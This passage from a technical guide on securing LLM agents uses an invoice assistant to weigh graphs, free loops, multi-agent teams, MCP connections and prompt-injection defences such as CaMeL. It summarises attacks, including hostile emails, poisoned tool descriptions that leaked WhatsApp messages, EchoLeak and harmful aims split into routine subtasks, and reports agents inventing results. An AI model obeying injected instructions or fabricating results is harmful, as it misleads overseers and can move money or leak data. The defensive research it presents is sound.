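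Graphs are easy to test because each step has a known input and a known successor, but they handle unexpected cases badly. When a supplier sends one invoice for three orders, this graph can only pass it to a clerk. If half the invoices are like that, the company has gained little. Strands Agents recommends graphs for work that a developer could draw on a whiteboard, which seems a fair test.

### One agent in a free loop

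The same assistant as a free loop has a simpler drawing:

```
request -> model -> tool call -> framework runs any of the five tools
             ^                                    |
             +-------------- result --------------+
```

The model can now look up three orders for one invoice, ask the supplier about a missing page and continue when the answer arrives, even if nobody foresaw the case. But it can also call "schedule payment" first. The system prompt may tell the model to compare the amounts before that call, and the developer can measure how often it does so, but nothing in the loop enforces it.

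The framework can enforce limits on turns, time or money. These are worth having, since *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. The limits cap the cost of a run but do little to prevent a wrong payment, which takes only one call.

A developer can get much of the graph's guarantee in a free loop by putting the rule in the tool. The code behind "schedule payment" checks for a record that the comparison program has passed the invoice, and blocks the payment if there is none. The model can then call the tool at any point without paying an unmatched invoice. This protection still holds if the developer later adds more agents, as long as every payment goes through that code. The graph still has the advantage of always running the comparison. A model in a loop may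 never run it, which would leave a valid invoice unpaid.

### Several agents and the messages between them

The best safety argument for several agents is that they can have different permissions. For example, a reader agent can open emails but have no other tool, while a payments agent schedules payments and never opens an email. The reader then cannot make a payment itself, however persuasive an email is, whereas a single agent with all five tools could. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests separate roles of this kind, called Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with strict controls on each handoff.

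Limits on each agent do not automatically limit the combination, though, as the closure of the assistant's tools showed. Here, messages connect the agents. Suppose the reader agent reports that "Harlow Paper has confirmed its new account". The payments agent, like the afternoon session that worked from the morning's notes, cannot tell that this came from an unsolicited email. In one of the agencies' scenarios, agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until resources run short. Some of them start inventing results, which agents further down accept as true.

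Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what a message may contain. Microsoft's workflows check that each message has the type the next component expects. If the reader can return only an order number and an amount, it has no field for passing on a bank account. A wrong order number would still pass the type check, so the payments side still has to look the order up.

### How errors add up over twenty steps

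Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

About one invoice in three goes wrong. Now add a checker after every step that repairs 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and

$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{20} = 0.996^{20} \approx 0.92$$

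The apparently strong case for a second agent that reviews the first depends on two assumptions. One is that the checker never damages correct work. If it also spoils 1% of the correct steps, success drops to about 76%. The other is that the checker repairs every kind of error equally well. If instead half the errors come from something that also misleads the checker, such as a forged letterhead, it repairs 80% of the other half, or 40% of all errors, and success is about 79%.

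Dependence between errors can help or hurt. When one bad scan causes every error on an invoice, the errors fall on that invoice instead of being spread across several, so more than 67% of invoices may come out right. But dependence makes voting less effective. Three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent. If the same emails mislead all three, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

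### Errors that agents share

Agents in one system often run the same model on the same documents, so they are likely to make the same errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of false information depends on where it enters a system. They built six multi-agent workflows, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, and tested each with three of Alibaba's Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

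The largest model was the most accurate on clean input but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dependence, because the shared error also reached more agents. Accuracy started low in some workflows (38% in one), and stronger models might resist better. The warning still applies to the invoice assistant, because a forged invoice is shared input, and three agents that read it provide much less than three independent checks.

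Errors also spread when only one agent starts with them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in systems built with six frameworks. In five of the six, the claim ended up with every agent, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work. Their model of the process treats each message as one chance to pass the claim on. If $\beta$ is the chance that a message containing the claim persuades its reader, then an agent that reads $n$ such messages adopts the claim with probability

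$$1 - (1-\beta)^n$$

In networks where all agents talk to each other, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.37. A single message then succeeds 37% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 75% of the time. The formula treats the three as independent attempts, although all three may repeat the same original mistake. Agents rarely abandoned a claim after adopting it, with an estimated rate of at most 2.5% per round in the four network shapes tested.

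*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In another, an agent dropped its correct view after criticism from its peers.

Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. If two agents read the same email about a supplier's changed bank account, their judgments should count as roughly one opinion. A phone call to the supplier adds information that neither agent has.

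### How multi-agent systems fail

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They first developed a taxonomy, *MAST*, by reading 150 runs closely, and human annotators reached high agreement in applying it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A language model then labelled 1,642 runs. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

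| Group | Share of failures | What it could look like in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Nobody told the payments agent what to do with a credit note |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The reader knows that an invoice is disputed and does not pass this on |
| Task verification | 23.5% | A checker confirms that the payment file opens but ignores the amounts |

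The problems in the largest group would also affect a single agent, since vague instructions cause trouble in any structure. The last row describes a common pattern in the data, in which a verifier existed but made only superficial checks. Two redesigns that Cemri and colleagues tried helped somewhat, raising success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points.

The shares are proportions of observed failures, so they do not give the probability that a system will fail. The study also did not compare these systems with a single agent doing the same tasks, and it used models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, though even a more capable payments agent cannot recover a fact it lacks. A more recent taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on failures when agents deliberate over several rounds.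 It allows several labels per run because failures often have interacting causes. It drew only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same behaviour is harmless.

### Harmful aims in routine-looking pieces

Dividing work among agents can also hide its purpose. A dishonest clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier might ask for a new supplier record, then a neater invoice, then a payment. An agent that receives only one of these requests sees ordinary office work.

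In *JailFlowEval*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks of this type. They presented 2,827 harmful aims from six existing test collections as subtasks at four stages of a workflow: planning, execution, review and improvement. They report a substantial risk that a model would continue the harmful task, and that the review and improvement stages raised this risk most. Many models were more willing to polish a harmful draft than to write one. The Claude models refused most often, and models with downloadable weights were less safe as a group than closed ones.

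The ranking of the stages is less certain than the overall result. In one of the two cases the paper describes in detail, the review stage produced the fewest harmful completions of the four stages. In the other, the improvement stage tied for the fewest. The researchers also worded the requests to attract fewer refusals, so the risk does not come from the staging alone. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by late 2026. They received an invented work history in a prompt and did not run in a live pipeline.

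Liu and colleagues recommend checks at every stage and on intermediate documents, since a check on the first request may not detect a problem. For the invoice assistant, a rule applied at the moment of payment would be stronger still. If the payment tool blocks payments to any supplier that a second employee has not confirmed, the clerk gains nothing by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts.

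### When more agents help

Using several agents can improve results, on some tasks by a large margin. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison so far in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent structures on six sets of tasks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 configurations in total. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave each team the same total iteration limit as a single agent.

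A team with a coordinating agent succeeded 63.1% of the time on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for one agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third looked at operations. Every team did worse than one agent on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. Agents working separately succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one agent, a relative loss of 70%. Each step in these tasks depends on the one before, and the teams spent their effort dividing up jobs that took one agent three moves. Averaged over all the tasks, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%.

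The study's best-known numbers concern *error amplification*, and readers can easily misunderstand them. The last column below follows from the average success rates.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Reported trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs simply joined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
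| Agents that debate as peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is a trace-level figure, which Kim and colleagues define as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the text of the runs. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it is highest for independent agents, for which they record no coordination failures. They put the amplification of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the trace-level figure had no significant effect of its own on performance. A coordinator that checks results still looks better than joining unchecked outputs, but the advantage is far smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

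They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their model picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. The threshold is less certain, because the effect behind it was no longer clearly significant after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Their office tasks, which used 16 tools and are the closest to invoice processing, don't fit the rule neatly, since one agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and debating agents raised that to 66.4%.

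Part of the apparent benefit of teams comes from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see whether teams still did better than a single model that answered several times and chose its final answer by vote. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one model answering once, the team had no advantage over the vote. In data from one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a vote over five answers reached 74.7%.

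Discussion can make good agents worse. In a simple model from the same paper, let $p$ be the share of agents that are right, $a$ the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the chance that it misleads a right one. One round changes the share by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

which is negative whenever $p > a/(a+b)$. If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start out 90% right fall to 84% after one round. Real agents don't have such fixed chances, but the model explains how discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

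Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when every agent has already seen the same evidence, messages cannot add information and can only help the agents use it better. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a related argument and found that single agents matched or beat teams when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. They expect teams to catch up when one agent handles a long context poorly, or when the team uses more tokens. Teams can also fail when their agents have different evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents that ran an open-weight model, they scored below random guessing on four-choice questions.

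The best workflow depends on the model as well as the task. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared two workflows for writing programs with machine-checked proofs. Splitting the job into subgoals for several agents worked better with Gemini 3, while a single agent working in sequence did better with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A multi-agent workflow that was worth its cost with one model may therefore not be worth it after an upgrade.

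For the invoice assistant, most of this favours a graph. The steps for one invoice depend on each other, as in the planning tasks, and a developer can list them in advance. Different invoices rarely depend on each other, so the company can run many copies of the graph at once without any messages between them. Invoices that fail the comparison can go to a single agent in a free loop, which investigates the problem and drafts a reply for a clerk but has no payment tool. The parallel runs still share one payment queue. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, two runs may each find a match within the same second, so the code that writes to the queue has to enforce one payment per invoice.

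## Connecting tools: identity, permissions and isolation

So far, the invoice assistant's tools have been functions its own developer wrote. Many companies connect tools through MCP instead, so the code behind "schedule payment" may run on a server that another company operates and updates. The main MCP software kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), though many of those probably come from automated builds.

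### One tool call, boundary by boundary

The company's application contains an MCP *client*, which exchanges messages with each server. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or a request passes between parts that do not deserve the same trust. Suppose the maker of the accounting system offers an MCP server with a payment tool. One call crosses such a boundary at each of six steps:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a *schema*, which defines the arguments the tool accepts.
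2. The framework puts the descriptions into the model's context. Here text crosses from the server's operator to the model, and it sits in the same context as the clerk's request.
3. The model writes a tool call, such as "schedule payment" for order 4471. The call crosses from the model to the client, which can check it, show it to a clerk or refuse it.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request, normally with an *access token*, a credential that shows what its holder may do. The server has to check the token and the arguments, because it cannot know what the client checked.
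5. The server calls the accounting system with a separate credential, and the accounting system decides what that server may do.
6. The result returns to the client, and the framework adds it to the context. It may contain text that a supplier wrote.

The rules for these messages also address the silent failures that users of agent frameworks often report. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server should mark a failed lookup as an error, and the client should pass the error to the model so it can try again. A server can also publish a schema for its results. A client that checks results against the schema would detect a missing amount but not a wrong one.

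### What changed in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project released a new version of its specification on July 28, 2026. In the previous version, a client opened a session, and the server could issue an identifier that the client then sent with every request. The new version removes these sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it.

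A server that stores information between calls now returns a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, the payment server might return "batch_7f3a" when the assistant opens a batch of payments, and require that handle for each payment the assistant adds. If the server accepted the handle as proof of identity, anyone who stole or guessed it could alter the batch. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to accept handles as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to the user who created it.

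This check does not help when both handles belong to the same assistant. If a hostile email gets the model to use the handle for next month's batch instead of today's, the check will still pass because the assistant owns both. The payment code needs its own rule about which invoices belong in which batch.

*Issuer validation* guards against an attack on the login process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, a standard under which an *authorization server* issues access tokens, usually after a user agrees. A client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client send it a login code that an honest server issued. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the client records the issuer it expects before the user logs in. It then compares that record, character for character, with the issuer named in the response, and must not use the code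 if they differ. Authorization servers do not yet have to name themselves in the response, and if one neither does so nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects to make naming mandatory in a future version.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers also can no longer start a request to the client. If the payment server needs a clerk's confirmation, it answers the assistant's call with a question. The client asks the clerk, then repeats the call with the answer attached. A server can therefore prompt the clerk only while it is handling a call. A malicious server can still wait until the model calls one of its tools, then prompt the clerk, and ask again if the clerk declines.

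These repeated calls could cause double payments. When a server asks the client a question, it may attach saved state, which the client returns with the answer. If that state affects permissions or payments, the server must protect it against tampering. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that the state expire quickly and work only for the same user and request, but warns that these measures do not guarantee single use. A clerk's approval of one £4,800 payment could count twice unless the server records that the approval has been used. If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client also has to send a new request, even though the server may already have paid. A payment queue that allows only one payment per invoice prevents both mistakes.

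Akamai, a company that sells security products, credits the revision with eliminating session hijacking, unsolicited prompts and weak authentication. The authentication claim is overstated, because a server may still run without authentication. Stolen handles can also cause much the same harm as stolen sessions if a server doesn't check who is using the handles. Old and new servers will probably run side by side for some time, so a reviewer should record which version each server uses.

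### What the protocol leaves to others

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project sets out security principles on user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but acknowledges in its introduction that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The table compares the principles with what the July version requires.

| Subject | What the protocol requires | What it leaves to implementers | What it cannot enforce |
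|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A server that uses authorization must accept only tokens issued for that server | Whether to use authorization at all; how long tokens last | Honest names: clients and servers report their own |
| Consent | A server may question the user only in reply to a client's request | Whether a person can refuse a tool call (recommended); what the screen shows | That users understand and agree to each action |
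| Tool descriptions | Clients must distrust a tool's behaviour labels unless they trust its server | Which servers to trust; how to tell apart tools with the same name | That people treat tools as cautiously as any other code |
| Data | Servers must validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs | Whether clients check results and log calls (recommended) | That applications share data only with consent |

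Even the "musts" in the second column are instructions to developers, not enforced properties. A server that ignores them can still exchange messages with every client. The company cannot tell from outside whether the payment server validates its inputs. A reviewer should treat each "must" as an assumption and look for evidence, such as the server's code or a test in which the server rejects a token meant for another service.

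### What the NSA found

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from May, the US National Security Agency (NSA) described weaknesses in MCP and the systems that use it. The agency worked from the November 2025 version. The July revision only partly addresses the four findings that matter most for the invoice assistant:

- Authorization is optional. Many implementations have no authentication at all, and those that do often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. Authorization remains optional in the July version, although a server may show each caller only the tools that its token permits.
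- Approvals do not cover later changes. A user approves a server once, and its operator can often change what it does or which data it reads without a new prompt. Servers can now tell clients how long a tool list stays fresh, but the July rules on tools do not require clients to seek approval again when the list changes.
- Tool names can collide. An attacker can give a tool the same name as a trusted one, so that the system runs the wrong code. The July text recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name. It advises against using the name that a server reports for itself, since two servers can report the same one.
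- Logs are thin. Many implementations record little or nothing, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who did what. The July version recommends that clients log tool use but does not require it.

The NSA gives no counts, so its sheet shows that these weaknesses occur but not how often. One of its broader criticisms is now out of date. The NSA objected that MCP reverses the usual pattern by having servers query clients, but the July version no longer lets servers do this on their own initiative.

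### Confused deputies and misleading descriptions

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The invoice assistant becomes one if a stranger's email gets it to schedule a payment. The stranger doesn't need a password, because the bank receives a valid request from the company.

The same problem can arise at login without any mistake by a model. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many clients to one outside service that knows them all under a single client ID. *Security Best Practices* describes the attack, which would go like this for the accounting service:

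1. A clerk logs in through the proxy and agrees to give it access. The accounting service leaves a cookie in the clerk's browser to remember this consent.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and names the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The clerk clicks a link from the attacker. The accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the accounting service as the clerk.

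To prevent this, the proxy must get the clerk's consent separately for each client, on a screen that shows the client's name and the address that will receive the code. The July version discourages the type of automatic registration that step 2 relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to another service. With forwarding, a thief could use one stolen token at several services, and the second service could log the wrong caller.

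Tool descriptions give attackers a more direct way to influence the model. In a demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers connected a client to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the second use, so reviewing it at installation would not have revealed the attack.

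The attack works because text from both servers enters the same context. If the invoice assistant used an outside server for exchange rates, that server's description could contain an instruction to email supplier prices to a stranger. The instruction could influence the model even if the assistant never looked up an exchange rate.

Some clients use labels that servers attach to their tools, such as "read-only", to decide whether to ask for confirmation. In a March article, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that a client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server. The project is also considering labels for tools that read private data, see untrusted content or send data out, so that a client could detect the combination of all three, known as the lethal trifecta. A malicious server can mislabel its tools, so the company should write its own labels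 for the tools it uses.

Broad permissions increase the damage from every such attack. Users of the GitHub server gave it access to all their repositories. The NSA reports that this let malicious or compromised tools copy private content into public repositories without the user's knowledge. A token limited to one repository would have prevented most of this copying. Likewise, the invoice assistant needs access to the invoice inbox but not the rest of the company's email.

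### Setting up the connection

The following procedure gives the assistant the least access it needs and limits the damage if something goes wrong.

1. Give each agent its own identity. If the reader agent and the payments agent have separate accounts, the logs show which one acted, and the company can suspend one while the other keeps working. Neither should borrow a clerk's login.

2. Issue short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. A thief who steals a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it, unless the thief also steals the credential that renews it. Permissions can also build up during a long run. When a server rejects a call for lack of permission, MCP's rules encourage the client to request a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing one. The company should therefore set a maximum at the authorization server, and an unattended assistant should stop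 and ask a clerk.

3. Check permission on every call. Clients already have to send the token with every web request, so the server can check it each time. But a token may reflect the permissions that existed when it was issued. If the finance manager suspends the assistant at 10:00, a token that lasts until 10:10 may keep working unless the server also consults a current list.

4. Pin the tool definitions. After reviewing a tool, the developer stores a *hash* of its name, description, schemas and labels. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes. The client compares hashes each time it fetches the list and blocks any altered tool until someone has reviewed it. This would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. As Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out, the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at any time, whereas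 a server on the user's own machine needs a software update, which few people inspect. Pinning has a limit, because an operator can also change the code behind a remote tool and leave its description alone.

5. Run each local server in a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system restricts access to files, the network and other programs. Without one, a local server has the same privileges as the client. A server that only converts invoices to text could then read a bank credential stored elsewhere on the machine. In a sandbox, it could have access to the invoice and nothing else.

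6. Allow only known network destinations. An outgoing proxy can block all the others, including addresses inside the company's network that a malicious server may supply during login. One such address is where cloud machines fetch their own credentials. The proxy can't judge what goes to an approved destination, though. In the GitHub case, the private and public repositories were on the same service.

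The July version also puts the name of the requested tool in each web request's header, so a gateway between client and server can block unlisted tools without reading the rest of the message. But *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) argues that a conventional firewall cannot inspect a request's purpose. The tool name "schedule_payment", for example, does not show whether the company owes the money.

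### A payment policy for the invoice assistant

The developer therefore writes rules for payments themselves:

```
agent: invoice-assistant
allowed tools: read_inbox, look_up_order, schedule_payment, send_email
any other tool: refuse

schedule_payment(invoice, order, amount)
  account = verified account of the supplier on the order
  refuse if the supplier has no verified account
  refuse if the invoice already has a payment
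  refuse if payments on the order, with this one, exceed its value
  ask the finance manager if payments to the supplier
      over seven days, with this one, exceed £5,000
```

The model never supplies an account, as the hazard analysis suggested. Only clerks can add an account to the verified list, after confirming it by phone. Every refusal goes to a clerk so that valid invoices do not stay unpaid.

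These rules have to run on the payment server, and only that server should hold the bank credential. If the rules ran in the client, anyone with the assistant's token could avoid them by using a different client. The server also has to check and record each payment as a single operation, since two parallel runs could otherwise both pass the same check.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger emails new bank details for Harlow Paper | Stopped: the money goes to the account already on the list |
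| A tool description tells the model to pay another account | Stopped: the payment tool has no argument for an account |
| An £8,000 payment arrives as two of £4,000 in one week | The second waits for the finance manager |
| A supplier resends a paid invoice under a new number | Stopped if the order is fully paid; otherwise open |
| A thief steals the assistant's token | Limited: the thief can pay only verified suppliers, but can read the inbox and send email |
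| An email tells the model to send a supplier's prices to a rival | Open |
| A supplier bills for goods it never delivered | Open: the invoice matches the order |
| A fraudster persuades a clerk to verify a false account | Open |
| An intruder takes over the payment server | Open |

As long as the server, the list and the credential are secure, no output from the model can send money to an unverified account. This enforced property holds even if a hostile email controls the model completely. The drawback of the ceiling is that a supplier that sends three £2,000 invoices a week will need the finance manager's approval every week, though the company could set a higher limit for such suppliers. The company could close the gap in the sixth row by limiting email to colleagues or having code fill in the prices from the recipient's own orders.

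### One security layer for nine frameworks

A company that uses several frameworks would have to build these controls into each one. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose a common layer instead. Code at each boundary verifies a digital signature on every request, checks the request against written policies, and blocks it if either check fails. They report connecting nine frameworks with adapters of 200 to 500 lines each, and finding no missed violations or false alarms in 174 test cases.

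In their policy language, a policy has a set $R$ of allowed operations, a set $D$ of denied ones and a set $C$ of limits. Two policies combine as follows:

$$R' = R_1 \cap R_2, \qquad D' = D_1 \cup D_2, \qquad C' = \text{the stricter of each limit}$$

If the company sets a ceiling of £5,000 and a department sets one of £8,000, the combined ceiling is £5,000. The proof that adding a policy never adds a permission follows almost directly from this definition. The property is useful because a department can write its own rules without loosening the company's.

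A policy can also require an *attestation*, a signed record that an earlier step has finished. The payment tool could require one from the program that compares invoices with orders, whichever framework or agent requests the payment. The attestation would prove only that the comparison ran, not that its inputs were right.

Only five of the nine frameworks that Rajagopalan and Rao claim to secure are agent frameworks: LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack. MCP and Agent2Agent are protocols, and Rajagopalan and Rao themselves class OpenAI and Claude as model interfaces. An adapter lets the layer intercept calls made through a framework, and the guarantee covers only those calls. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that applications cannot bypass the framework or tamper with the checking code. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to reach a service by another route, unless that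 service also verifies signatures.

A valid signature also shows only which agent sent a request and that nobody altered it on the way. If a supplier's email takes control of the model, the assistant will sign the fraudulent request like any other. Only a policy about accounts would stop the payment, and Rajagopalan and Rao leave users to write the policies. In their scheme, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so if the policy with the payment ceiling fails to load, requests have to satisfy only the remaining policies. The payment server should instead refuse every payment until the expected policy loads.

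The test results are not enough to establish how the layer would perform against real attackers. Even if all 174 cases were attacks drawn at random from those a company will face, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence, despite zero misses in the test. Rajagopalan also works for a security company, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

A further claim, that the number of user policies grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, seems to rest on a miscount. The logarithm gives the number of levels in an organisation. A company of 1,000 people with groups of ten at each level has three levels but 111 units: 100 teams, ten departments and the company itself. Somebody has to write 111 policies unless most teams inherit their department's rules.

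A layer like this could replace much of the invoice assistant's custom code for identities, signatures and logs, but the company would still have to decide who may verify an account.

### Flaws in the software underneath

All these controls run on software that can itself have security flaws. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a serious one, listed publicly as CVE-2025-49596. According to the NSA, the program accepted unverified input, so an attacker could send crafted messages that made it run the attacker's code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

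The payment policy would not protect a company if its developer kept the live bank credential on the same machine as the Inspector. The attacker could take the credential and use it without calling the payment tool or involving a model. Developers should therefore test with separate credentials that cannot move real money.

Attackers can also put malicious code in software that the company chooses to install. A local MCP server is a program that someone downloads and runs, and the malicious code may be in the server itself or in the command that starts it. *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full command and ask for approval before running it. Few accounts clerks could judge such a command, so the company should have a developer approve new servers. The NSA recommends auditing the servers' code and keeping an inventory that lists each server's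 version and known flaws. It also warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so new flaws may go unfixed.

Pinning software versions blocks malicious updates but also blocks fixes. A team that had pinned an early version of MCP Inspector would have kept the flaw after the fix came out. Testing every release is hardly practical, because a package may change several times a week. A workable compromise is to pin every version, assign someone to follow security notices, test security fixes as soon as they appear, and leave other updates for a scheduled review.

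## Keeping untrusted text from directing actions

The payment policy blocks payments to unverified accounts, but an attacker can still email the model instructions to send one supplier's prices to a rival. Nobody could write a rule for every such case, so researchers have looked for ways to limit what outside text can influence.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the data separately. If a customer's name contains a command, the database still treats it as a name. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the clerk's request and the supplier's email in the same context, and only training makes it favour the clerk's request. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that nobody knows how to reliably make a model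 follow instructions in one kind of text and treat another kind purely as data.

The model has to use the email, because the amount and the order number come from it. The wording alone doesn't show whether a sentence like "Please use our new bank account from March" is a routine notice or the start of a fraud. Siu and colleagues therefore define this kind of prompt injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A filter that receives only the text has no information about the source or the user's objective.

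How much harm a hostile instruction can do depends on the rest of the system. If a model has no tools, obeying a hostile email can only make it write a bad answer. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, depended on several parts of the system working together. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put confidential data into a web address, which the employee's software then loaded without a click. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

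Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build this into an agent, and the table shows how each applies to the invoice assistant.

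| Pattern | In the invoice assistant | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *Action selector*: the model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | A clerk asks what is overdue, and the model picks the "overdue invoices" report | Nothing through the results |
| *Plan then execute*: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The list is: read the email, look up the order, schedule the payment | Change the arguments, such as the amount |
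| *Map-reduce*: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One model per attachment answers whether it is an invoice | Get its own document misclassified |
| *Dual LLM*: one model plans and uses tools, and a second, without tools, reads outside text | The planner handles a variable called "amount" without seeing its value | Change the value |
| *Code then execute*: the model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The program reads, extracts, looks up and pays | Change values that the program passes on |
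| *Context minimisation*: the framework deletes a request once it has served its purpose | A supplier's question becomes an order search, and the model writes its reply without the question | Affect the search, but not the reply's wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file, instructions in a hostile file could lead it to email other files to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no, a hostile file can at most be misclassified as an invoice and sent to accounting, which an attacker could also achieve by supplying an actual invoice.

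Each pattern gains security by ruling out some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language model. A company that needs an agent only to pay invoices gives up much less than one that wants a general-purpose assistant.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

The dual LLM pattern stops an email from choosing which tools run, but the email can still supply a bad value to the right tool. If the planner sends a document to whatever address the second model finds in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from:

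1. A *privileged* model receives the clerk's request but no outside data. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When a line depends on the meaning of outside text, the interpreter sends the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a set type, such as a number or an email address.
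4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. It then allows the call or denies it, and a denied call can go to the user for approval.

For the request "Pay the invoice that Harlow Paper sent this morning", the privileged model might write:

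```
email = read_inbox(sender="Harlow Paper", date="today")
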